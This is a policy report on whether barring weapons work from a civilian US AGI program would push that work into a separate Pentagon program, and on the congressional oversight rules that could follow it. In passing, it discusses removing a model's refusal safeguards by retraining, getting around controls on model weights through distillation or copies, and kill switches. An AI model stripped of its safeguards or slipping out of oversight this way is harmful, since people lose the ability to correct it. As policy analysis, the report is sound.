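The US government already runs a large AI program with no firewall against weapons work, and the Pentagon still has its own AI program, part of it classified. A civilian firewall therefore can't have created the Pentagon's program, but one around a future AGI program might make the Pentagon's larger or more secret. How much would depend on whether the armed forces trained a frontier model themselves, adapted a copy of the civilian one or bought one from a company.

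### Cancer research and warheads in one program

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). Under the order, the Department of Energy is connecting government supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data into one system, the American Science and Security Platform, which scientists will use to train AI models for research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the goal is to double the productivity of science within a decade. Genesis is not an AGI project, but it is large. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) puts it at $5 billion, and *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026) counts 297 projects in its first year.

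Trump's order on Genesis does not bar weapons work, and it compares the program to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of the problems the program will tackle, has 33 entries from more than 15 agencies. One entry is about childhood cancer and another is about the physics of quarks. At least three are about designing or producing nuclear weapons. For one of these, the Energy Department and the Pentagon plan to automate much of the design, simulation and testing of nuclear and conventional weapons, and hope to cut development from years to months. For another, AI would invent and test new ways to purify plutonium.

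The program's first working demonstration came from weapons work. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, announced a test vehicle called Aires Tide. Its engineers had designed it with AI and two supercomputers and made it with 3D printing. In May they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army range in Utah. NNSA (2026) says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, but gives no dollar figures, so the comparison is hard to assess.

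The civilian and military parts of Genesis would be difficult to separate. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026), joint teams from the department's science offices and its weapons agency work on the listed problems under shared management. Los Alamos and Sandia, both weapons laboratories, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy and critical minerals. Despite the weapons work, outside partners had committed more than $800 million by July 2026, according to the program's official page, the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

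If Congress barred weapons work from Genesis, that work would probably continue almost unchanged. The weapons agency has its own laboratories and owns both supercomputers used for Aires Tide. The displacement rate would be close to 1, but the work would stay in the same department, with people who already do it in secret. Outsiders might lose a little information. They can now read a public list that includes both AI-designed warheads and cancer research, and a separate weapons program might not publish such a list.

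### The Pentagon has its own program anyway

The strategy that Hegseth signed on January 9 (Department of War, 2026) includes seven leading projects. One will test new ways of fighting with AI, and another will build AI agents to help commanders with tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Hegseth also ordered faster work on "special initiatives" described only in classified annexes. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the danger that an AI system will not do what its makers intended. A new board meets monthly and can waive any internal rule that the law does not require.

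Military use of AI has grown quickly. A Pentagon official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) said about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump returned to office in 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, and about half a million used it heavily. The official said frontier models would also go onto the secret and top secret networks and into special access programs.

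The Pentagon has published less about who is in charge of its AI work. Its AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in the fall, after Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now named only two officials. Spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven.

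The Pentagon does all of this with no firewall in place, so it is baseline work. That weakens one argument for letting a civilian program build weapons, that the armed forces would then not need a secret program of their own. Genesis builds weapons, and Hegseth even directs the Pentagon in his strategy to use the Genesis platform, yet the classified annexes still exist.

The baseline program could also make displacement easier. It has cleared staff, secret networks and contracts with most of the leading AI companies, so a project barred from a civilian AGI program would not have to start from nothing. A firewall today would probably displace a larger share of the barred work than one in 2016, before Maven began, but it would add that work to an already large program.

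### What the AGI proposals say about military use

In 2024, Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The recommendation, as Hastings-Woodhouse quotes it, includes no limit on military use, and such a limit is unlikely given that the original Manhattan Project existed to build a bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a US national project would probably alarm other countries, which might see it as an attempt to develop extremely threatening weapons.

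Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, comes closest to proposing a firewall. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a "CERN for AI" in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian effort. They would first build very secure chips and data centers, then work together on safety, and only then train systems well beyond human intelligence. They would share the results with the whole world.

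He is much less sure what to do about armies, and calls this "one of the hardest parts". One of his ideas is to keep frontier AI civilian and negotiate separate arms control agreements on weaker systems, such as autonomous weapons. Another is to allow military projects, perhaps only defensive ones, and spread the defenses widely so that nobody gains from attacking. He also hopes the project would reduce demand for military AI, because a rival's military systems would make up a shrinking share of the world's AI. The displacement argument's first claim, that demand persists, would then be partly wrong. But this would take years, and the armed forces would still want AI in the meantime.

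*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, sets out a more detailed plan modeled on Intelsat. Forethought describes the paper as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the other founding members would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Private companies would develop the AI under contract, but the project would own it.

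One of the plan's stated aims is to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications" of AI, and it promises cooperative non-member countries that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. But the plan does not specify whether members' own armed forces could use the AI for defense, intelligence or weapons design. Deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so America's partners might be able to block a military version. However, the draft treaty does not settle whether lending a model to an army counts as deploying it.

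Intelsat is also an awkward precedent. The Pentagon chose to build its own communications satellites just before Intelsat began, partly because other governments would own a share of the network. Forethought wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches in the data centers, so American generals might similarly object to an AI model that Germany and Japan could switch off.

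Of these plans, only Brundage's starts with a firewall, and he might drop it. The displacement argument is therefore against a rule that has barely been drafted in the best-known proposals.

### Three ways the work could move

The table compares the main options for armed forces that could not get weapons work from a civilian AGI program. The computing figures are this report's own rough calculations, explained below, and the staff numbers are guesses.

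| | Train a separate frontier model | Adapt a copy of the civilian model | Buy from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 290,000 advanced chips for 100 days | 16 chips to run one copy; about 2,900 for 100 days to retrain it heavily | Enough to run the model on military networks |
| Specialist staff | Several hundred | A few dozen | Mostly contract and security staff |
| Time | Two years or more | Weeks to months | One month is the goal; several months is common |
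| Easiest to hide | The model's abilities and test results | Almost everything after the copy leaves | What the military uses it for |

#### Training a second model

Forethought would require permission for any training run above 10^27 calculations, which is a reasonable minimum for a serious attempt at the frontier. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that rate, one chip would need 10^27 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^12 seconds to complete it. Finishing in 100 days would therefore take about 290,000 chips.

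At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $8.7 billion, more than the whole Genesis Mission. Newer chips do more work, so the army would need fewer, but each one costs more. Buildings, power and failed experiments would add to the cost. The American defense budget is close to $1 trillion a year, so the Pentagon could afford one such run if Congress agreed.

A secret military program might not be able to keep up for long. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. That extrapolation is bold, and the real figure could be far lower. But Forethought wants the civilian project to pay for runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. At ten times the size, the chips in this example would cost $87 billion.

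A second frontier program would also be hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the data center would need about 400 megawatts, enough for more than 300,000 American homes. Brundage thinks secure government data centers are much smaller than the biggest private ones, because Nvidia's known sales leave little room for large secret purchases and the defense budget has no huge unexplained items. The budget evidence is weaker, since the government hid the NRO's funding for decades. But the NRO did not need this much electricity, which is harder to hide than money.

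A secret military program might find researchers harder to get than chips. Hegseth has told the armed forces to use special hiring and pay rules to attract AI talent, but they would be competing with companies and the civilian program. Forethought expects that some of the best American researchers would hesitate to work on any government project, and presumably more would hesitate to join a secret military one. The shortage may not last, because Forethought takes seriously the possibility that AI will soon do much AI research itself, which would let the armed forces train a model with a far smaller team.

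#### Copying the civilian model

The history of rockets is a poor guide to AI, mainly because AI models can be copied. The Army lost its space program when von Braun's engineers moved to NASA, but a civilian AI program could give the Pentagon a copy of its model weights and still have the model itself.

Running a trained model costs far less than training it. Frontier companies rarely disclose the size of their models, but suppose one has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file would be one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold and run the model. They would cost about $480,000, compared with $8.7 billion for the chips that trained it. Serving thousands of officers at once would take many more chips, but the military could add them gradually.

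The military would also want to change the model. It might train the model on secret intelligence or weapons data and remove its tendency to refuse violent requests, which takes little computing for anyone who holds the weights. If these changes took 1 percent of the computing used to train the original model, 2,900 chips could make them in 100 days. Part of an ordinary data center would be enough, and nobody outside would notice anything unusual.

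The military use of a model can therefore move elsewhere even if its development does not. The civilian program could obey its firewall and publish its research while a few dozen people elsewhere turned its model into a weapon. An outsider looking for a secret military AI program would look for a giant data center and find none. The firewall would also stop the people who know the model's flaws best, those in the civilian program, from helping to make the military version safe.

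Displacement depends largely on how the rule is written. A narrow firewall would bar the civilian program from doing weapons work itself, while a broad one would also bar it from giving its weights to anyone who does. The Space Act was narrow, and it made it a national aim for NASA to pass on discoveries of military value. An AGI law that copied this language could effectively require the program to hand over its weights. Under a narrow firewall, the displacement rate for most uses of AI would probably be close to 1.

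A broad firewall would do more to reassure foreign partners and rivals, but it would also give the Pentagon a stronger reason to train or buy a model of its own. Both international proposals would make it difficult to copy the civilian model's weights secretly. Brundage wants security so tight that nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree to unlock them, though it says this may not be technically feasible.

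A single copy would also lose value quickly. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". If he is right, the military would have to come back for each new version, and the civilian program's managers would at least know how often it did.

#### Buying from companies

The Pentagon already buys most of its advanced AI from private companies. Before 2025, its staff relied on models that the official quoted by Harper called "homebrew", some of them from an Air Force laboratory. Commercial models have since replaced these on GenAI.mil. Buying is cheap because investors and other customers have paid for the training. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to leading AI companies had a ceiling of $200 million, about 2 percent of the cost of the chips in the training example. Hegseth's strategy openly relies on the "hundreds of billions" that private companies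 are investing.

Buying AI models takes the Pentagon longer than it would like. Hegseth wants the military to have each new model within 30 days of its public release. OpenAI's ChatGPT was added to GenAI.mil only at the end of August 2026, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). By September 10, more than six months after breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of the company's classified work to other companies, although it had finished the switch on Maven well before that.

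Military users don't get everything that ordinary customers do, either. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not read the official's e-mail or build agents. Access seems to vary, though, since a senior Pentagon official had said earlier in the year that staff had used the service to create 100,000 agents. Restrictions like these give the armed forces some reason to want a model they fully control.

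The contracts and the companies' names are often public, but the uses are mostly secret, and suppliers differ in how much they can see, as the dispute with Anthropic showed. A firewall around a government AGI program would not make this work any more secret than it is now. As long as companies can train frontier models and sell them to the Pentagon, the firewall would have little effect on how much AI the military has. It might still help the civilian program attract foreign partners.

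### Would a monopoly on training keep displacement low?

The best case against the displacement argument is that a serious AGI program might be the only one. Under Forethought's proposal, the project's members would ban frontier training outside it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an American project might do the same by using emergency economic powers to take most of the available computing power, though she notes that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible. Either way, the Pentagon could not train its own frontier model, and no company would have a new one to sell. If there were also a broad firewall, the Pentagon could not get a copy of the project's model.

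The Pentagon is already short of chips. Cameron Stanley, who runs its AI office, said in September 2026 that "we don't have the capacity" and that the whole industry had the same problem. He was talking mainly about running models, which takes much less computing at any one time than training a frontier model. If the armed forces struggle to run the models they buy, they can't start a program to rival a civilian monopoly.

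So a monopoly that the government could enforce would probably lower the displacement rate, but not to zero, because much military work does not need a frontier model. Software that recognizes a tank in a drone video can be quite small, and Stanley himself wants models no bigger than their task requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of the barred work could use small or older models and the other 40 percent needs a frontier model. Even a perfect monopoly would leave a displacement rate of 0.6, above the break-even rate of 0.5 in the earlier example. But the 40 percent that stopped might include the most dangerous projects, such as an AI that designs new weapons by itself, and a government could reasonably care more about those than the rest.

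The monopoly might also contain an exception for the military. Forethought's draft treaty would bind governments, and so presumably their armed forces. But permission for an outside training run is not on its list of major decisions that need a two-thirds vote. Other decisions need only a simple majority, and the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. It could therefore approve a Pentagon training run without any foreign votes, as long as inspectors could check that the model would not be able to automate AI research. Defense officials would probably find this gap, though it may be an oversight in a rough draft.

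A monopoly would also increase the pressure on the civilian program to do weapons work. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a weapons laboratory it had not wanted, after the Air Force and its allies in Congress pushed for one. Generals who could get frontier AI from only one place would push much harder, and the president could ask Congress to repeal the firewall. A president who used emergency powers to give a civilian program the country's chips could also use them to give some of those chips to the Pentagon. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use such powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits.

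The effect would in any case be slow to appear. When a monopoly began, the armed forces would still have the models already installed on their secret networks and could keep adapting them. At first, those models would be nearly as good as the civilian program's. Each new civilian model would widen the gap and give the military more reason to want the firewall removed.

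## Oversight rules that follow military work into a separate program

Supporters of a firewall can accept that military work will move to another program and still defend the firewall, if the law extends oversight to wherever the work goes. American law already requires officials to report secret programs to Congress. But the reporting rules mainly cover new programs and spending. An existing secret program can get a copy of an AI model at almost no cost, so officials may not have to report the transfer.

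### What Congress hears about secret programs

The Pentagon requested $89.9 billion for classified programs in fiscal year 2025, or 10.6 percent of its budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The figure may be higher, because some classified spending may not be labeled classified. Part of the money passes through the Pentagon to intelligence agencies. Several laws determine who in Congress hears about this work.

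| Kind of work | Who hears | When | What they may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon special access program | Armed Services and Appropriations committees | 30 days before it starts | What an existing program later acquires |
| Special access program in an ordinary civilian department | Party leaders, the department's own committees and two general oversight committees | 30 days before it starts | Same |
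| Secret program in an intelligence agency | Intelligence and Appropriations committees, and party leaders | Before it starts, then at least every six months | What it receives from other agencies, unless a briefing covers it |
| Other intelligence activities | Intelligence committees, or sometimes four of their members | Usually within 14 days of an agency deciding to report | Anything the agency considers too minor |
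| Covert action | Intelligence committees, or eight senior members of Congress | As soon as possible after the president approves it | Traditional military activities, which the law exempts |

The U.S. Code also provides for two yearly reports on the Pentagon's special access programs. One justifies each new program and names existing programs with similar technology or missions. The other briefly describes each program and gives its costs and milestones. But according to a note in the Code, the duty to send both reports ended on December 31, 2021. Unless another law has revived it, the 30-day notice is the main protection left in this statute.

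For a waived program, the law guarantees the missing information only to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee and subcommittee, at most 12 people. The Pentagon must still give the 30-day notice, but the law doesn't specify how much the notice must reveal. The Pentagon also runs secret programs under another label, and the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* sets similar rules for them. The secretary can start one immediately if waiting would do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, but must tell the committees within 10 days.

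Intelligence agencies call their equivalent a controlled access program. Only people with permission to see some of these programs know that they exist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022). In December 2024 Congress added a rule, found in the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, that requires an agency to notify Congress before it moves a "capability" out of a controlled access program to another intelligence program or to the Pentagon. The agency can skip the notice to deal with an urgent counterintelligence problem or to keep access during a reorganization. Of these laws, this one comes closest to making oversight follow secret work when it moves.

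The remaining rules depend heavily on how officials classify an activity. Intelligence agencies decide for themselves which activities are significant enough to report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). Congress has also complained that the military describes too much of its work as preparation for future operations. Under that label, the armed forces could collect intelligence without telling the intelligence committees or facing proper scrutiny from the defense committees.

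### A military office asks for the weights

Suppose Congress has created a civilian AGI agency with a narrow firewall that still lets the agency share its model. A Pentagon office already runs a special access program on weapons design. It asks the agency for the newest weights and plans to retrain the model on secret weapons data.

Under current rules, the office probably wouldn't have to tell Congress about the transfer. The 30-day notice does not apply because the office is not starting a program. A yearly report might not reveal the transfer either, because copying a file barely changes a program's costs and the law requires only a brief description. Congress would get a notice if the office created a new special access program for the model, but a waiver could limit the later details to those 12 people.

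If the NSA asked for the weights instead, it would have to notify Congress before creating a controlled access program to hold them. The 2024 transfer rule would not apply, because the weights would come from a civilian agency. The rule would apply if the NSA later passed its retrained version from that program to the Pentagon.

The head of the civilian agency could refuse the Pentagon's request, but the Pentagon could then appeal to the president. Congress would first have to find out about the transfer, and could stop it only by passing a law or withholding money. The public would find out only if someone announced or leaked it.

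### A duty to report what moves

Congress could close much of this gap by extending the 2024 rule to the civilian AGI program. The civilian agency and the military office would each have to give the committees that oversee either program 30 days' notice of any transfer of weights, large grant of computing power or loan of staff. The civilian agency could report a transfer without knowing its military purpose. If only one of the two reports arrived, legislators would know that something was wrong.

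The main drawback is delay, since Hegseth wants the armed forces to have each new model within 30 days and the waiting period alone would use up that time. An emergency exception, with notice due 10 days afterward, would help but would also encourage overuse. Reporting every engineer who changed jobs would be intrusive and might deter people from working for either program, so the rule should probably cover only loans of engineers and transfers of whole teams.

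If the rule failed, the most likely reason would be that the office got the model's abilities without getting the file from the civilian program. It could send the civilian model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. It could also buy a copy from a contractor that already had one. The law would therefore have to cover bulk use of the model and copies held by companies.

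Even a complete report might reach only people who can't discuss it publicly, as Senator Wyden found when he asked about Total Information Awareness. Publishing the number of transfers each year, without the recipients' names, would at least let outsiders see how much work was moving.

### Conditions that travel with the model

The civilian agency could attach conditions to every copy of a model it gives the military, such as keeping certain safeguards, recording how the model is used and letting inspectors test any retrained version. The conditions would have to bind later versions, whoever paid for them, much as section 8131's successor clause was meant to cover programs that followed Total Information Awareness.

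The military may want to remove the safeguards that matter most to the civilian program. Forethought's draft treaty for an international project calls for AI with no loyalty to any single country or person, but a Pentagon version would presumably have to serve the United States in a war. The draft also calls for models that nobody could realistically make unsafe, a standard that today's models do not meet.

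Enforcement is therefore the weak point, as it was for the limits in Anthropic's contract. The civilian agency could instead keep the weights in its own data centers and let the military use the model from there, roughly as OpenAI does. Some agency staff would then need clearance to see the military's secret questions. The military would also depend on an agency that could cut off its access, which is similar to the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic.

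A bipartisan Senate bill written for a different purpose contains some useful wording. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to say who can access their model weights, report stolen weights within 72 hours, and report worrying model behavior within seven days of determining that it is serious. The companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

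The bill gives the Pentagon information about its suppliers but gives Congress and the suppliers no new information about the Pentagon. A law on transferred models would need to require the military office to give the same kind of information to the civilian agency and Congress.

### A ban on frontier training elsewhere

A ban like the one in Forethought's plan would go further than the reporting duty, making a rival frontier program illegal rather than just visible. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act for a national ban, but the Act might not be enough without approval from Congress or the courts.

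A monopoly has a serious drawback, because everyone would depend on one program's competence and good intentions. Forethought supports a monopoly but lists abuse of concentrated power and slower innovation among its disadvantages compared with regulated private companies. Inspectors would also need access to secret military data centers, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the Pentagon was obeying the rules.

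The ban would not stop the office in the example. Forethought's threshold is a training run of 10^27 calculations, and retraining with 1 percent of that computing would take 10^25. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would make it a tenth of the 10^26 at which President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required companies to report their training runs. Many ordinary projects would then need permission.

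The rules would also be hard to enforce against the United States. Forethought lists enforcing the project's agreements among the decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 percent, could block any penalty for its own secret training run. Under a purely national ban, the president would have to enforce the rule against their own defense department.

### The same safety rules for both programs

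Congress could also apply one set of safety rules to any model above a certain level of ability, whichever agency held it. A weapons laboratory can't follow a rule that its AI must refuse to help design weapons, so the shared rules would have to cover matters such as whether people can reliably stop the model, whether it hides what it is doing, and how well its weights are protected.

Hastings-Woodhouse offers a detailed starting point in her plan for a centralized American AGI project. Technical teams would report on a model's dangerous abilities at three points:

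- at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter
- each time the effective computing power behind it grew by a set factor
- whenever it showed an ability on an agreed list

She notes that companies have used factors ranging from two at OpenAI to six at Google DeepMind. Staff could file a formal objection through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve the objection. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each new stage.

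The reports would go to the project's leaders, auditors and risk team. Congress would have to add itself to that list and extend the rules to copies that left the project.

Recent defense laws contain parts of such a system. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. It requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The committee's members are senior defense officials, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), so it provides planning rather than outside oversight. The act also includes security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys and a framework for assessing AI models, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Lawfare reports that the act gives Congress more information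 about how the Pentagon uses autonomous weapons, including its legal reasoning, and requires intelligence agencies to track whether their AI is safe and lawful.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous systems and shut them down, and that the systems record how they chose targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though it does not ban its use in choosing nuclear targets. The House Armed Services Committee published a subcommittee draft with its own program for reporting AI incidents, alongside a framework for deploying new models quickly.

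Neither version was law by mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was the committee's version. The Senate committee's rules concern how military systems behave, so a military program would not trigger them just by receiving a civilian model's weights.

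Waivers and a lack of testers could easily weaken common rules. The rules would have to be in a statute so that Hegseth's AI board could not waive them. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office would probably have to rely on the developers' own results.

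### The same request under each option

The table applies each option to the Pentagon office's request, assuming that Congress adopts only that option.

| Rule | Who must hear of the request | Who may refuse it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's law | Probably nobody in Congress | The civilian agency's head or the president | Nothing |
| Duty to report | The committees for both programs, 30 days ahead | The same people, but Congress has time to object | The yearly number of transfers |
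| Conditions on copies | The agency's inspectors | The agency, if the office rejects the conditions | The standard conditions, but not whether the office obeys them |
| Ban on outside training | Nobody, if the retraining is small enough | The agency's head or the president | Nothing about this request |
| Common safety rules | Whoever tests both programs' models | The testers, if the retrained model fails | Perhaps the number of incidents |

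Forethought's full plan would change the answer for the training ban. Six of the nine founding countries would have to agree before anyone could unlock a copy of the weights, so any four could refuse the Pentagon. That protection would come from dividing the encrypted weights, if that proves feasible, and wouldn't require a training ban.

The reporting duty is the cheapest option and the one most likely to warn Congress before the copy leaves. It also makes the other options more useful, since inspectors and testers can't examine a copy they don't know about. But it doesn't give anyone a new power to refuse, so Congress would still need common safety rules to control what the office does with the model.

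### Would a single program be easier to oversee?

A skeptic might reply that rules like these will always have gaps, and that only a single program doing both civilian and military work can be properly overseen. The people who know the model best would work with the people adapting it for war, one group of auditors could examine everything, and nobody would have to track copies of the model. The natural precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was well informed.

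The U.S. Code's rules on special access programs give this view some support. An ordinary civilian department has to report these programs to more of Congress than the Pentagon does, and a waiver does not limit those reports to committee chairs and ranking members. Weapons work inside a new civilian AI agency might therefore be reported to more legislators than the same work at the Pentagon.

But this advantage depends on which agency runs the program. Although the National Nuclear Security Administration is part of the civilian Department of Energy, it reports its special access programs to the defense committees, according to the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*. Under a waiver, only the committees' chairs and ranking members get the details. An AGI project run from the White House might have to report only to party leaders, under a law for programs that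 no other reporting rule covers. According to congress.wiki, it could not spend money until it had briefed them. Congress could also remove this advantage without moving any work by requiring the Pentagon to report its AI programs to the wider group.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, displacing 80 of the civilian program's 100 units of military work left 130 units in the separate program and raised the total without oversight from 60 units to 78. New rules would bring that total back to 60 if they cut the share of the separate program's work that escapes oversight from 60 percent to about 46 percent (60 / 130).

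If 1,000 units were already outside, the rules would only have to cut that share to about 58 percent (630 / 1,080), because they would also cover all the baseline work. The Pentagon already has a large AI program, so overseeing it even modestly better could outweigh the harm from displacement.

The skeptic could accept the new rules and still oppose the firewall. With 1,000 units outside and 58 percent of outside work escaping oversight, keeping the 100 units inside, where 30 percent escapes, would leave about 613 units without oversight, compared with 630 under the firewall. The single program would leave less work without oversight until the rules cut the outside share to 37.5 percent (0.3 / 0.8). But the difference of 17 units is small, and a government might reasonably accept it to attract foreign partners and keep its civilian research open.

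Both approaches also need legislators who are willing to object. The Senate Armed Services Committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI in the same bill that sets limits on them. The committee's members would receive the notices about transferred weights, and many might welcome the transfers. That is a good reason to also send the notices to the civilian program's committees, whose members have less at stake in the military's success with AI.
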